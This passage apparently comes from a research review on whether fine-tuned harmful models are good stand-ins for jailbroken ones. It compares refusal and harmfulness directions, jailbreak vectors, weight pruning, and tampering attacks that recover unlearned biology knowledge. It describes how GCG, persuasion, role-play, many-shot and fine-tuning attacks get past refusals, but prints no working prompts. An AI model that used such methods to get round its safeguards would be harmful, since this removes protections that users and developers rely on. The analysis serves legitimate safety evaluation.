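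A baseline in *ALIGNBEAM* supports the same point with real data. On Llama-3.1-8B, Chawla and colleagues tried hard-prefix priming, which presumably makes every answer begin with the same fixed words. The model then refused 97.7% of AdvBench requests, compared with 94.4% under guidance from the safe model. It also refused 29% of harmless requests in JailbreakBench, compared with 26% under guidance. The fixed opening therefore steered the model about as well as the safe model did, without predicting anything about the target's preferences.

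A steering test could also wrongly count the transfer as a failure. A small Intruder might rank the target's harmful tokens correctly but with too little confidence to change the target's output. Predicting the tokens matters most when researchers use the Intruder to explain a jailbreak or to label tokens as harmful. If the only aim is to make a model refuse, successful steering on a wide range of jailbreaks would be enough.

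### A direct test

A direct test would compare the Intruder with a target that a prompt has really jailbroken. Researchers would collect successful jailbreaks and confirm with a strict judge that the answers were harmful. At each position t in an answer y, they would then calculate two quantities for every token v:

H(v) = log P_I(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log P_S(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

J(v) = log P_T(v | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log P_T(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

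Here x is the plain request and x′ is the jailbreak version. H measures how much more likely a token is under the Intruder than under the Sentinel, and J measures how much more likely the jailbreak makes that token in the target model. All the models receive the same partial answer, so earlier differences in wording can't affect the comparison. If the token preferences transfer, H and J should rank the tokens similarly.

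Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement. With n tokens and a difference g between each token's two ranks, it equals 1 − 6 Σg² / [n(n² − 1)]. Suppose the target in the worked example responds to the plain question with probability 0.95 on "I", 0.03 on "The", and 0.01 each on "Sure" and "Chapter". H then ranks the tokens "Sure", "The", "Chapter", "I". The odd string produces the same order, so the correlation is 1. The story request produces the order "Chapter", "Sure", "The", "I", which gives a correlation of 0.4.

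Even 0.4 overstates the agreement, since "I" comes last in both orders only because the Intruder and the jailbroken target have both stopped refusing. Without "I", the correlation falls to −0.5 for the story and stays at 1 for the odd string. Researchers should therefore report results with and without refusal tokens, and report the first few positions separately, since the difference between safe and harmful models is usually largest there. They should also measure how well two jailbreaks of the same target agree with each other, because no Intruder could be expected to match both if the agreement is weak.

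To test transfer, researchers would repeat this with three Intruders, made from the target itself, a smaller model in the same family and a model from another family. For the Intruder from another family, they could compare the probabilities of short strings instead of tokens. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) provides ways to calculate the probability a model gives to text that a different tokenizer has split.

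No published study appears to have run this test, but several have used parts of it. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found where each token chosen by an aligned model ranked in the base model's predictions after the same text, and called a position shifted if the token ranked below third. The same method would work with a jailbroken target in place of the aligned model and an Intruder in place of the base model.

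Bach and colleagues came closer to testing whether token preferences transfer by giving a base Llama model and an aligned one the openings of harmful answers. They counted the tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the aligned model did, and at every position the count was higher in harmful contexts than in ordinary ones. This shows that the difference between the models depends on the context, but neither model had been fine-tuned on harmful data, and the count does not compare the ranking of tokens with the ranking in a jailbroken model.

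Zhao, Yang and colleagues compared the ten most probable tokens of a harmful-output model with those of safe models. But they do not show that the safe models had been jailbroken, so the overlap they found may mostly consist of tokens that would be probable for any language model after the same words.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared three versions of a Qwen model on one harmful answer. The base version and a version fine-tuned on insecure code both gave the answer a much higher probability than the safety-trained version did. The paper suggests that fine-tuning returns a model to its earlier behaviour instead of teaching it something new. If jailbreaks also return a model to its earlier behaviour, an Intruder and a jailbroken target should agree well, but the comparison did not include any jailbreaks.

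*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) provides a useful way to test transfer between model sizes. It mapped steering directions, including one for refusal, from Gemma-2B to Gemma-9B, then measured how closely their effects on individual examples correlated with those of directions found in Gemma-9B itself. This test is stricter than checking whether the refusal rate rises, because the transferred direction must affect the same examples as the larger model's own. A similar test of SafeAligner would use the target model's own token probabilities under a jailbreak as the standard for comparison.

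## Whether fine-tuned and jailbroken models fail in the same way internally

Two models can assign high probability to the same tokens for different reasons. One may no longer detect that a request is harmful, while the other detects it and complies anyway. The mechanism claim concerns these reasons, and it matters because a detector or repair developed on a model fine-tuned to produce harmful outputs is likely to work on a jailbroken model only if both fail for roughly the same internal reason.

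Kabir and Tiganj made three altered versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or removal of the refusal direction. All six models scored near the maximum of 5 for harmfulness on AdvBench and HEx-PHI. But the models differed in how they rated harmful requests, how closely they resembled the original model and how far the researchers could restore their refusals.

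### Rating a harmful request and answering it

In the *self-audit* test, Kabir and Tiganj asked each model to rate a harmful request instead of answering it. The model rated how far the request violated a safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it asked for. Each possible rating had a letter, such as A for 1 and J for 10. The researchers read the model's rating from the probabilities it gave those letters as its next token, so a badly formatted answer couldn't affect the result.

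After reinforcement learning, Qwen and Llama both rated harmful requests about as severely as the original models did, even though they answered the same requests when asked directly. After supervised fine-tuning, both models' ratings fell sharply. Removing the refusal direction lowered the ratings somewhat in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama. A model can therefore comply with harmful requests and still be able to identify them as harmful when asked.

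The collapse is harder to interpret, because the supervised models had also become much worse at following instructions in general. A model that can no longer use a rating scale will rate every request badly, including harmless ones. The test used only harmful requests, so it couldn't separate this problem from a failure to recognise harm. It also couldn't distinguish a model that recognised harm from one that preferred the letter J. Adding harmless requests would help with both problems.

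The models' descriptions of themselves were even less informative. When Kabir and Tiganj asked the Qwen models how likely they were to refuse harmful requests, most gave very high ratings, although the altered ones almost always complied.

The researchers next tested whether a model's ability to recognise harm could change its behaviour. Before each harmful request, they added an instruction to consider whether the request was unsafe, whether a safe assistant should refuse it, and whether an answer would enable harm. The table shows the average harmfulness of the answers without and with this *safety reflection*.

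| Original model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 → 1.0 | 4.8 → 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0 → 2.7 | 4.9 → 2.5 |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reflection suppresses harmful answers much more after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. This is true for Qwen, but for Llama, reflection lowered the score by 2.3 points after reinforcement learning and by 2.4 after supervised fine-tuning, though they describe the latter change as negligible.

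The Llama result also weakens their explanation that reflection works when a model has kept its ability to recognise harm. The supervised Llama model's ratings had collapsed, yet reflection lowered its harmfulness score by nearly half. The model may have responded to the word "unsafe" without being able to use the rating scale. Or the longer prompt may have confused an already damaged model, whose incoherent answers then received low scores. Reading a sample of the answers would probably show which of these happened.

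### How far the activations move

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), each of which updates the token's activations. Kabir and Tiganj recorded these activations in the original and altered models on 128 harmful prompts, then compared them layer by layer.

They used two measures of similarity. The first, *centred kernel alignment*, has the formula

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

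X contains the original model's activations and Y contains the altered model's, with one row per prompt. Each column has its average subtracted, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and close to 0 if they have little in common.

For *representational similarity analysis*, the researchers calculated the distance between the activations for every pair of prompts in each model (8,128 distances for 128 prompts), then compared the two models' distances. If the original and altered models both place two requests for the murderer's name close together and a question about roses far away, the similarity is high even if every individual activation has changed.

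On both measures, the models trained by reinforcement learning stayed closest to the originals and differed mainly in the later layers. The supervised models differed most, and throughout the network. When the refusal direction was removed, Llama's activations began to diverge in much earlier layers than Qwen's.

A model can score high on similarity to the original and still be unsafe. Refusal may depend on a very small part of the activations, which a measure of overall similarity can easily miss. For example, the models trained by reinforcement learning stayed closest to the originals but were as harmful as any of the others.

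### Restoring the refusal direction

A more specific test changes the activations along the refusal direction and leaves everything else alone. Let v be the refusal direction in the original model, scaled to length 1, and let h be the altered model's activations at some layer. The number a = h · v measures how strongly h points along v. If a₀ is the corresponding number for the original model on the same prompt, the repair is

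h′ = h + λ (a₀ − a) v

where λ sets its strength. If the original model has a value of 6 on a harmful request and the altered model has a value of 1, a repair with λ at 1 adds 5v, which brings the value back to 6.

The models without a refusal direction had values close to zero, and the repair restored many of their refusals. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of the refusal signal than the supervised models did, but the repair worked only partially on them. It had essentially no effect on the supervised models.

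The success with the first group is unsurprising, because the repair puts back exactly what the researchers had removed. The failure with the supervised models is more informative, but it has at least two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have changed refusal in so many places that restoring one direction isn't enough, which is Kabir and Tiganj's interpretation. Or the repair may produce a good refusal signal that the later layers no longer turn into a refusal.

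The repair test is also rather generous, because it needs the original model's activations for the same prompt and the reported results use the best combination of layer and strength. Kabir and Tiganj caution that neither this test nor the similarity measures can establish whether a model's safety representations have survived. As described earlier, the training runs were not repeated and the supervised models were trained for longer, which alone could move them further from the originals.

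Kabir and Tiganj call all three methods jailbreaks, but each changes the model's weights, and they tested no prompt attacks. Their study can therefore show that equally harmful models may fail in different ways, but not which of them a model jailbroken by a prompt most resembles. In Huang and colleagues' tests of defences, Qwen1.5-7B became much safer on translated requests when it had to check its own answer. In that respect, it behaved more like the Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning than like the supervised one. This is only a hint, because checking a finished answer is a different task from reflecting on a request, and the two studies used different generations of Qwen.

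### Two fine-tuning attacks on one model

Even supervised fine-tuning doesn't always produce the same kind of failure. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on two sets of ten examples. One set paired harmful requests with compliant answers. The other taught the model a new identity and had it introduce itself at the start of each answer. Both models averaged about 4.5 out of 5 for harmfulness, and about three-quarters of their answers received the highest score.

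To test whether the models still recognised harmful requests, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. The probe was the difference between the original model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the prompt. In the original model, it distinguished the two kinds of request from about layer 14 onwards. In the model trained on harmful answers, it still worked in the middle layers, but its accuracy dropped sharply after layer 19. In the model with a new identity, it worked about as well as in the original.

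The two models also began their answers differently. Training on harmful answers lowered the logit of "I" by 14.9 and of "Sorry" by 10.3. The largest increase was 12.9, for "1", which often starts a numbered list. Identity training lowered "I" and "Sorry" by only 6.6 and 5.1, and the largest increases were for "Ful" (9.1) and "Of" (8.6), which are probably the beginnings of stock phrases in the training answers, such as "Of course". "Sure" rose by only 1.4 in the identity-trained model and isn't among the tokens listed for the other. A defence based on one model would suppress different openings from a defence based on the other, although both started as the same Llama-2 model and were about equally harmful.

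Leong and colleagues traced most of the change in the first token to the last layer. In both models, that layer favoured compliant openings strongly enough to overwhelm refusal signals from earlier layers. This supports the second explanation for Kabir and Tiganj's failed repairs. If a supervised model's last layers strongly favour "1" or "Here", restoring the refusal direction in earlier layers may have very little effect. However, Leong and colleagues used an older Llama model and much less training data.

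Forcing the fine-tuned models to begin with a refusal did not make them safe either. With the longest refusal openings the researchers tried, 50 tokens, the models still gave unsafe answers about half as often as they did without a forced opening. The model with a new identity was generally the less safe of the two. By contrast, the base version of Llama-2 rarely gave a harmful answer when Qi and colleagues forced it to begin with an apology. The two experiments used different requests and judges, but the gap is large enough to suggest that harmful fine-tuning weakens a tendency that even a base model has to finish a refusal once it has started.

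A prompt attack doesn't change the weights, so it can't permanently damage this habit. It might still override the habit, as in jailbreaks where a model refuses and then answers anyway. Giving forced refusals to jailbroken models would show how often this happens and would be a simple way to compare them with fine-tuned models.

### Activations during successful jailbreaks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied prompt attacks directly. They combined 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests and analysed the most effective types in Qwen1.5-14B, MPT-7B and two Vicuna models. For each type, they subtracted a model's activations at the end of the plain request from those at the end of the jailbreak version, and averaged the differences to get what they call a *jailbreak vector*.

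The vectors were fairly similar across attacks, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles). A vector from one attack also worked against other attacks. The researchers took jailbreaks that had already succeeded and subtracted one attack's vector from the model's activations as it answered. Averaged over all the attacks, between 0% and 14% still succeeded, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector of the same size. The vector from GCG stopped every attack in the three models where the researchers tried it, even though GCG's strings of odd words have nothing obvious in common with a role-play scene.

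Adding a jailbreak vector to the models' activations made them answer between 27% and 93% of plain harmful requests, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

Ball and colleagues conclude, convincingly, that the jailbreaks share a component, but it may be little more than the difference between refusing and complying. Every successful jailbreak has to move a model from refusing to complying, so any two jailbreak vectors would share that difference even if the attacks worked in quite different ways.

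They also tested whether jailbreaks work by weakening the model's internal representation of a request as harmful. They defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between average activations on harmful questions and on harmless rewordings of them. Most successful jailbreaks moved the activations away from this direction, strongly in Vicuna-13B and much less in MPT-7B.

However, the size of this shift did not predict success. Two attacks that hide the harmful question among harmless writing tasks tended to reduce the apparent harmfulness most, but one of them, which asks for several poems, succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna-13B. A role-play attack that casts the model as an evil confidant reduced it much less in Qwen and succeeded 97% of the time. Part of the reduction may come from where the researchers measured activations. The poem attack ends with a request for a haiku about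 philosophy, so activations at the end of the prompt may partly reflect the haiku.

Ball and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Their results are compatible with some jailbreaks working by hiding the harm in a request and others by getting the model to comply despite it.

### One measure for both kinds of attack

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest comparison between prompt attacks and harmful fine-tuning. The researchers first identify a problem with most earlier work, which usually takes activations from the few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's message in a chat model. These tokens strongly affect refusal. Without them, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B, and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-7B.

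They therefore compared two positions, the last token of the user's own text and the last formatting token. At each one, they calculated the average activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored any new request by

s = cos(h, m₁) − cos(h, m₂)

where cos is the cosine similarity, h is the request's activations, m₁ is the average for refused harmful requests and m₂ the average for answered harmless ones. They averaged s over all layers. A positive score means that the request looks more like the refused harmful group.

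At the last token of the user's text, the model's internal representations of harmful requests that it answered mostly resembled those of other harmful requests. At the last formatting token, they resembled those of other answered requests. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second. The first position therefore seems to represent harmfulness, and the second seems to represent the decision to refuse.

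Another experiment tested whether the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment of whether a request is harmful. The researchers added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No", as one would expect if that direction mostly produces words of refusal.

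Given these results, the harmfulness direction of Ball and colleagues and the probe of Leong and colleagues may have measured refusal more than harmfulness, because both came from the end of the prompt. Ball and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and repeated their analysis using the average over the whole prompt. They reached similar conclusions, but the effects were weaker in every model except MPT-7B.

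Zhao, Huang and colleagues then applied their harmfulness score to successful jailbreaks that used GCG strings, written templates, or arguments meant to persuade the model. They also used the score as a detector that labels a request harmful when the score is positive. The detector's accuracy is therefore the share of successful jailbreak prompts that the model still represents as harmful.

| Successful attack | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
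|---|---|---|---|
| GCG string | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

GCG almost never changed how harmful a request appeared, so it must get past refusal in some other way. Persuasion often did change it, and the effect of templates varied by model. Jailbroken models therefore don't all fail in the same way, and a stand-in that reproduces the internal effects of GCG may not reproduce those of persuasion.

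Harmful fine-tuning affected the harmfulness score much as GCG did. The researchers trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the scores of those requests hardly changed. A developer who tested this kind of detector only on fine-tuned models would think it very reliable, but it missed 58% of the successful persuasion prompts on Llama-2.

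Fine-tuning and GCG may differ in their effect on refusal. GCG strings and templates generally made the refusal score negative. Zhao, Huang and colleagues mention that fine-tuning changed the model's refusal representation about as little as it changed the harmfulness score. If so, the fine-tuned model had an almost normal refusal signal, but that signal no longer led to a refusal. This would fit Leong and colleagues' finding about the last layer.

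By contrast, Kabir and Tiganj found that their supervised models had lost much of the refusal signal. The training data may explain the disagreement. Zhao, Huang and colleagues trained their model on its own compliant answers, which they obtained by pushing its activations away from refusal. The model did not have to learn a new style, so this training probably caused less unrelated change than ordinary harmful fine-tuning does.

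*HARC* (2026) also reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It suggests that some jailbreaks exploit this gap by suppressing refusal whether or not the signal for harm is present. The persuasion results are a good reason not to extend this hypothesis to all jailbreaks.

### Weights that different attacks have in common

In a successful attack, the model must both get past its refusal and write the harmful answer. There is better evidence that different attacks share the second step. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues tried to find the weights this step depends on in Llama-3.1-8B and in two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

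They began with harmful answers to AdvBench requests. For each weight W, they calculated

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

where L is −log P(answer | request), the same loss that harmful fine-tuning minimises. The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as W increases. Setting W to zero changes the loss by approximately −I(W). A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2, for example, has a score of −0.1, so removing it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. Weights with large negative scores are therefore the ones that support harmful answers. The researchers left weights with positive scores alone, because those weights work against harmful answers.

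Many of the weights that support harmful answers also support ordinary ones, so the researchers scored the weights on ordinary instructions too and protected those with the largest scores, positive or negative. They then set the remaining harmful-answer weights to zero. These made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, or 40,000 to 80,000 of its 8 billion weights.

The approximation treats each weight separately, so it may not accurately predict the effect of removing thousands of them together. The pruned model's behaviour therefore has to be tested directly. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores, from 0 to 1, before and after pruning. The many-shot prompts place 256 invented exchanges, in which an assistant answers harmful questions, before the request. Base64 is a way of encoding text. Dashes mark attacks that didn't work on the unpruned model.

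| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play and translation | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| GCG | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
| Base64 | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Many-shot | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Benign fine-tuning | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Pruning almost eliminated harmful answers under role-play and GCG, although the researchers had not used either attack to choose the weights. It also worked across types of harm. Removing weights chosen from answers about malware, for example, greatly reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Removing a random set of weights, similar in number and location, had no comparable effect.

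Many-shot prompts on Llama were the main exception. With 16 invented exchanges, the pruned model was no safer than the original, scoring 0.245 against 0.218. One guess is that Llama learned from so many examples how to write a harmful answer without the missing weights, as it might from fine-tuning, but the Qwen models showed no such effect.

### What pruning can establish

Orgad and colleagues claim that the weights are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers. A model with all its other weights set to zero cannot function, since a harmful answer also requires grammar, facts and everything else in ordinary text.

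Even the claim that the pruned weights are necessary applies only if the model isn't trained further. Fine-tuning the pruned models on a few harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, although some of the new answers had the structure of harmful instructions without usable content. The models had evidently kept the underlying knowledge. Fine-tuning may have rebuilt the missing weights or changed others to compensate, whereas a prompt cannot change any weights.

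The pruned models also refused more often, even on some harmless requests for financial advice. Much of the reduction under prompt attacks could therefore come from more refusals rather than a lost ability to write harmful answers. To rule this out, the researchers removed the models' ability to refuse. Harmful answers still fell sharply, and the models often responded to harmful requests with repetitive nonsense. This is the best evidence that the pruned weights contribute to writing the answer itself. But it comes from models with altered weights, so it is weaker evidence about prompt attacks than the table might suggest.

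The choice of answers raises a similar concern. Orgad and colleagues say the answers came from a jailbroken version of each model, but they created that version by pruning the weights responsible for refusal, not with a prompt attack. This makes the result more impressive in one way, because weights chosen from an altered model's answers mattered for role-play and GCG. It also provides some support for using altered models as stand-ins when studying how models write harmful answers.

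Other results suggest that writing harmful answers and refusing are separate processes. Pruning the weights for one left the other mostly intact. Refusal depended on a small group of consecutive layers, while the weights for harmful answers were spread more widely. The pruned models could still detect harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, although the researchers sometimes had to supply the first few words of the response to stop the models from refusing.

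### Different ways in, a partly shared way of answering

The evidence for distinct mechanisms and the evidence for a shared one mostly concern different stages. Kabir and Tiganj, Leong and colleagues, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues looked mainly at how a model recognises harm and decides whether to refuse. Attacks differ a great deal at this stage. Persuasion can make a request look harmless, GCG leaves the signal for harm in place and suppresses refusal, and fine-tuning can push the model into complying at the last layer. Orgad and colleagues looked at what happens after that decision, when most attacks seem to rely on some of the same weights.

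This is much as one would expect, because a model has learned one way of writing instructions or describing a crime, and there is little reason for it to have a separate way for each kind of prompt. In the detective-novel example, the role-play prompt and the fine-tuning bypass the refusal differently, but both may then use the same weights to name the murderer.

Not every model fine-tuned to produce harmful outputs has the shared stage. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on narrow bad advice, for example about medicine, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Orgad and colleagues reduced it by pruning a small set of weights, but pruning the weights they had chosen for harmful answers did not reduce it. A model trained on bad medical advice may therefore be a poor stand-in for one that a user has persuaded to answer a harmful request, even if both produce harmful text.

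How much these internal differences matter depends on what the fine-tuned model is used for. Developers of a detector that reads a model's activations as it processes a request need real jailbreaks of several types, because attacks differ most at that stage. Researchers studying how a model composes a harmful answer can rely more on fine-tuned models, provided that fine-tuning hasn't taught the model a new way to compose one.

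Researchers could test that condition directly by using answers from successful prompt attacks to choose which weights to prune, then pruning them from a model already fine-tuned to produce harmful outputs. If the model stopped giving harmful answers, it would be relying on the same weights as the jailbroken one, whereas if it continued, fine-tuning would have created another way of producing them. Orgad and colleagues pruned first and fine-tuned afterwards, which shows that fine-tuning can restore harmful answers but not how it produces them in a model that hasn't been pruned.

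## Whether fine-tuning attacks predict the success of prompt attacks

Fine-tuning could be a useful stress test even if it works through different internal processes than a jailbreak does. Its success rate only needs to rank models by their vulnerability to untried prompts or set an upper limit on that vulnerability. Che and colleagues tested both uses on 65 models. The success rate of adversarial fine-tuning was an upper limit on the success of prompts for nearly all of them, but gentler forms of tampering were better for ranking the models.

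### How an attack can bound well and rank nothing

Suppose five models all refuse to name the murderer in the detective novel. Researchers try many prompts on each model, then fine-tune one copy of each heavily and another lightly. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Best prompt | Heavy fine-tuning | Light fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10% | 100% | 5% |
| E | 20% | 100% | 10% |
| F | 40% | 100% | 20% |
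| G | 60% | 100% | 30% |
| H | 90% | 100% | 45% |

Heavy fine-tuning gives a correct upper bound on prompt attack success for all five models, but it gives them all the same score, so it can't distinguish D, which is hard to jailbreak, from H, which is easy. Its correlation with the prompt results is undefined because the scores don't vary. Light fine-tuning ranks the models perfectly but fails as an upper bound for every one. An evaluator could correct the light fine-tuning scores by doubling them, but would only know to do so after running the prompt attacks.

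The *ceiling problem* is that scores at or near 100% hide the differences between models. If a fine-tuned copy's true success rate is 97%, the standard error over 100 test questions is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 100), or 1.7 percentage points, so scores of 95% and 98% could easily come from equally vulnerable models.

If fine-tuning attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time on every model, their success rate is also less useful as an upper bound on the success of prompt attacks. An evaluator could assume a 100% success rate for every model without training anything and would never underestimate the risk. A conservative estimate is useful only if it is well below 100% for models that are hard to jailbreak.

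### Recovering suppressed knowledge

The 65 models all came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Che and colleagues used eight methods to train it to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, a process known as *unlearning*. They saved eight versions from each training run and added one model that another group had published. To measure the knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology with both harmless and harmful uses. They measured an attack's success by how much it raised accuracy on these questions.

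They ran five prompt attacks. GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients to search for strings of tokens, and BEAST searches using the model's own token probabilities. The fourth attack is a version of PAIR, in which a second model writes an attack and keeps revising it. The fifth is a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

The six tampering attacks changed the model itself. Two altered its activations, one where the tokens enter the model and the other at a later layer. A third pruned some of its weights, and a fourth fine-tuned it on ordinary text. The last two fine-tuned it adversarially on biology papers, one using low-rank adaptation and the other updating all the weights. Fine-tuning took far less compute than any of the automated prompt searches, which is partly why it appeals to evaluators.

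The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the most successful version from each unlearning method, and for the original model. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
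| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Original Llama-3-8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |

Tampering recovered more knowledge than prompting from all eight altered models. The margin was between 23 and 40 percentage points for seven of them and 7 points for the one trained with TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Across all 65 models, the better of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64.

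The original model shows the opposite pattern. Nobody had suppressed its knowledge, so tampering had almost nothing to restore, but a good prompt could still raise its accuracy by 5 points.

### How strong is the evidence for the bound?

The result of 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it seems, because eight versions from the same training run are not independent tests. If each method counts once, the table shows eight successes out of eight. Even if the bound failed for 31% of new methods, eight successes out of eight would still happen about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

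The input attacks were also at some disadvantage because Che and colleagues designed each one to work on any question, whereas someone trying to jailbreak a model can tailor a prompt to a single request. The design made sense for their purpose, since they wanted a rise in accuracy to reflect recovered knowledge and not a prompt that forced one particular answer.

Fine-tuning on biology papers probably restored knowledge that the unlearned models still had, rather than teaching them new facts, which a short adversarial prompt could hardly do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. These models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text, far more than Che and colleagues used, which suggests that a brief attack could not easily teach missing knowledge.

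Che and colleagues' most demanding test of the bound used attacks from the UK AI Security Institute that only the institute's co-authors knew. Adversarial fine-tuning did at least as well as these attacks on 60 of the 65 models. The bound therefore failed on five models, up from one previously, which is some reason to expect more failures as prompt attacks improve.

### Which kinds of tampering rank models

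The researchers made a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack, then used *principal component analysis* to find out which attacks resembled each other. This method looks for a few combinations of columns that account for most of the variation between rows. Three combinations accounted for 89% of the variation, so a model's results under some attacks were quite informative about its results under others.

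However, the first of these combinations separated the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the other nine. Pruning, fine-tuning on ordinary text and attacks on activations tended to succeed on the same models as the input attacks. The first two were particularly similar to the input attacks that don't use gradients. The tampering attacks that provide the bound are therefore not the best for ranking models by their vulnerability to input attacks.

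The eight methods rank differently under prompt attacks and tampering. RMU, for example, had the second-largest rise in accuracy under prompts but the second-smallest under tampering. Spearman's rank correlation is about 0.3 between the two sets of rises and about −0.2 between the final accuracies. Eight models are too few for either number to mean much, but neither suggests that the best tampering attack is a good way to rank models by their vulnerability to prompts.

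The ceiling problem may be part of the reason, because adversarial fine-tuning brought seven of the eight methods to between 57% and 71%, close to the original model's 70%. Pruning and ordinary fine-tuning change a model without training it on hazardous material, so they may recover knowledge only where the suppression was already fragile, and prompts may depend on the same fragility.

The correlations also depend on how Che and colleagues weighted the models. They gave each one an *unlearning score*,

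score = (fall in biology accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original biology accuracy − 0.25)

where general ability is an average over three benchmarks. Representation rerouting lowered biology accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, which gives 0.43 / 0.45, or 0.96. TAR lowered them by 0.42 and 0.38 and so scored only 0.09. The weighting is reasonable, because a model that can barely write is a poor test of unlearning. But it means that the method designed to resist fine-tuning has almost no influence on the correlations.

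### Does tampering improve a prediction?

An evaluator will usually have run some prompt attacks already, so the practical question is how much tampering attacks improve the prediction. Che and colleagues used linear regression to predict the success of the strongest input attack on each model. They tested the regression on models from unlearning methods excluded from the fitting data. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 with input attacks alone to 0.83 when the predictors could include tampering attacks. That would be a rise from 59% to 69% in the variance explained.

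This comparison favours tampering attacks. Each figure is for the best set of predictors, and including tampering attacks gives many more sets to choose from. Four predictors can be chosen in 5 ways from the five input attacks, and in 330 ways when the six tampering attacks are added. The 330 sets include the original 5, so the best result could only improve or stay the same, and some of the gain may be luck.

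Che and colleagues argue that the gain is more likely an underestimate. The two most effective input attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, had a correlation of 0.88, so one was an unusually good predictor of the other. A truly new attack might resemble the known ones much less, in which case an evaluator would gain more from tampering. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it.

In a related test with three predictors, the five most accurate sets all included a tampering attack, and three of them included adversarial fine-tuning by low-rank adaptation. An attack that ranks models inaccurately by itself can still help in combination with other predictors, because it measures something they don't.

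Tampering helped predict only the worst case, and did not consistently improve predictions of how well input attacks would do on average. It also carried over poorly to another biology test, from the UK AI Security Institute. Accuracy on the two tests had a correlation of 0.64. After the researchers allowed for that, most tampering results were only weakly related to the remaining differences. Pruning and ordinary fine-tuning were again the exceptions.

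### Nine models trained to refuse or comply

After unlearning, a model attempts the question and usually gets it wrong, while a refusal-trained model may know the answer and decline to give it. Most people who talk about jailbreaks mean getting past refusals, so the smaller of Che and colleagues' two experiments is more relevant here.

Another experiment applied the same eleven kinds of attack to nine public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured the rise in each model's StrongREJECT score. Eight of the models refuse harmful requests, and one had been trained to comply with everything. The better fine-tuning attack raised the score more than the best input attack did on all eight models that refuse. The only exception was the model trained to comply, which, like the original Llama in the biology experiment, had little for fine-tuning to undo.

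The researchers found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and the success of input attacks. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. A single unusual model can also create or hide a correlation in a sample this small. The compliant model was unusual because its score was already high, so attacks couldn't raise it much.

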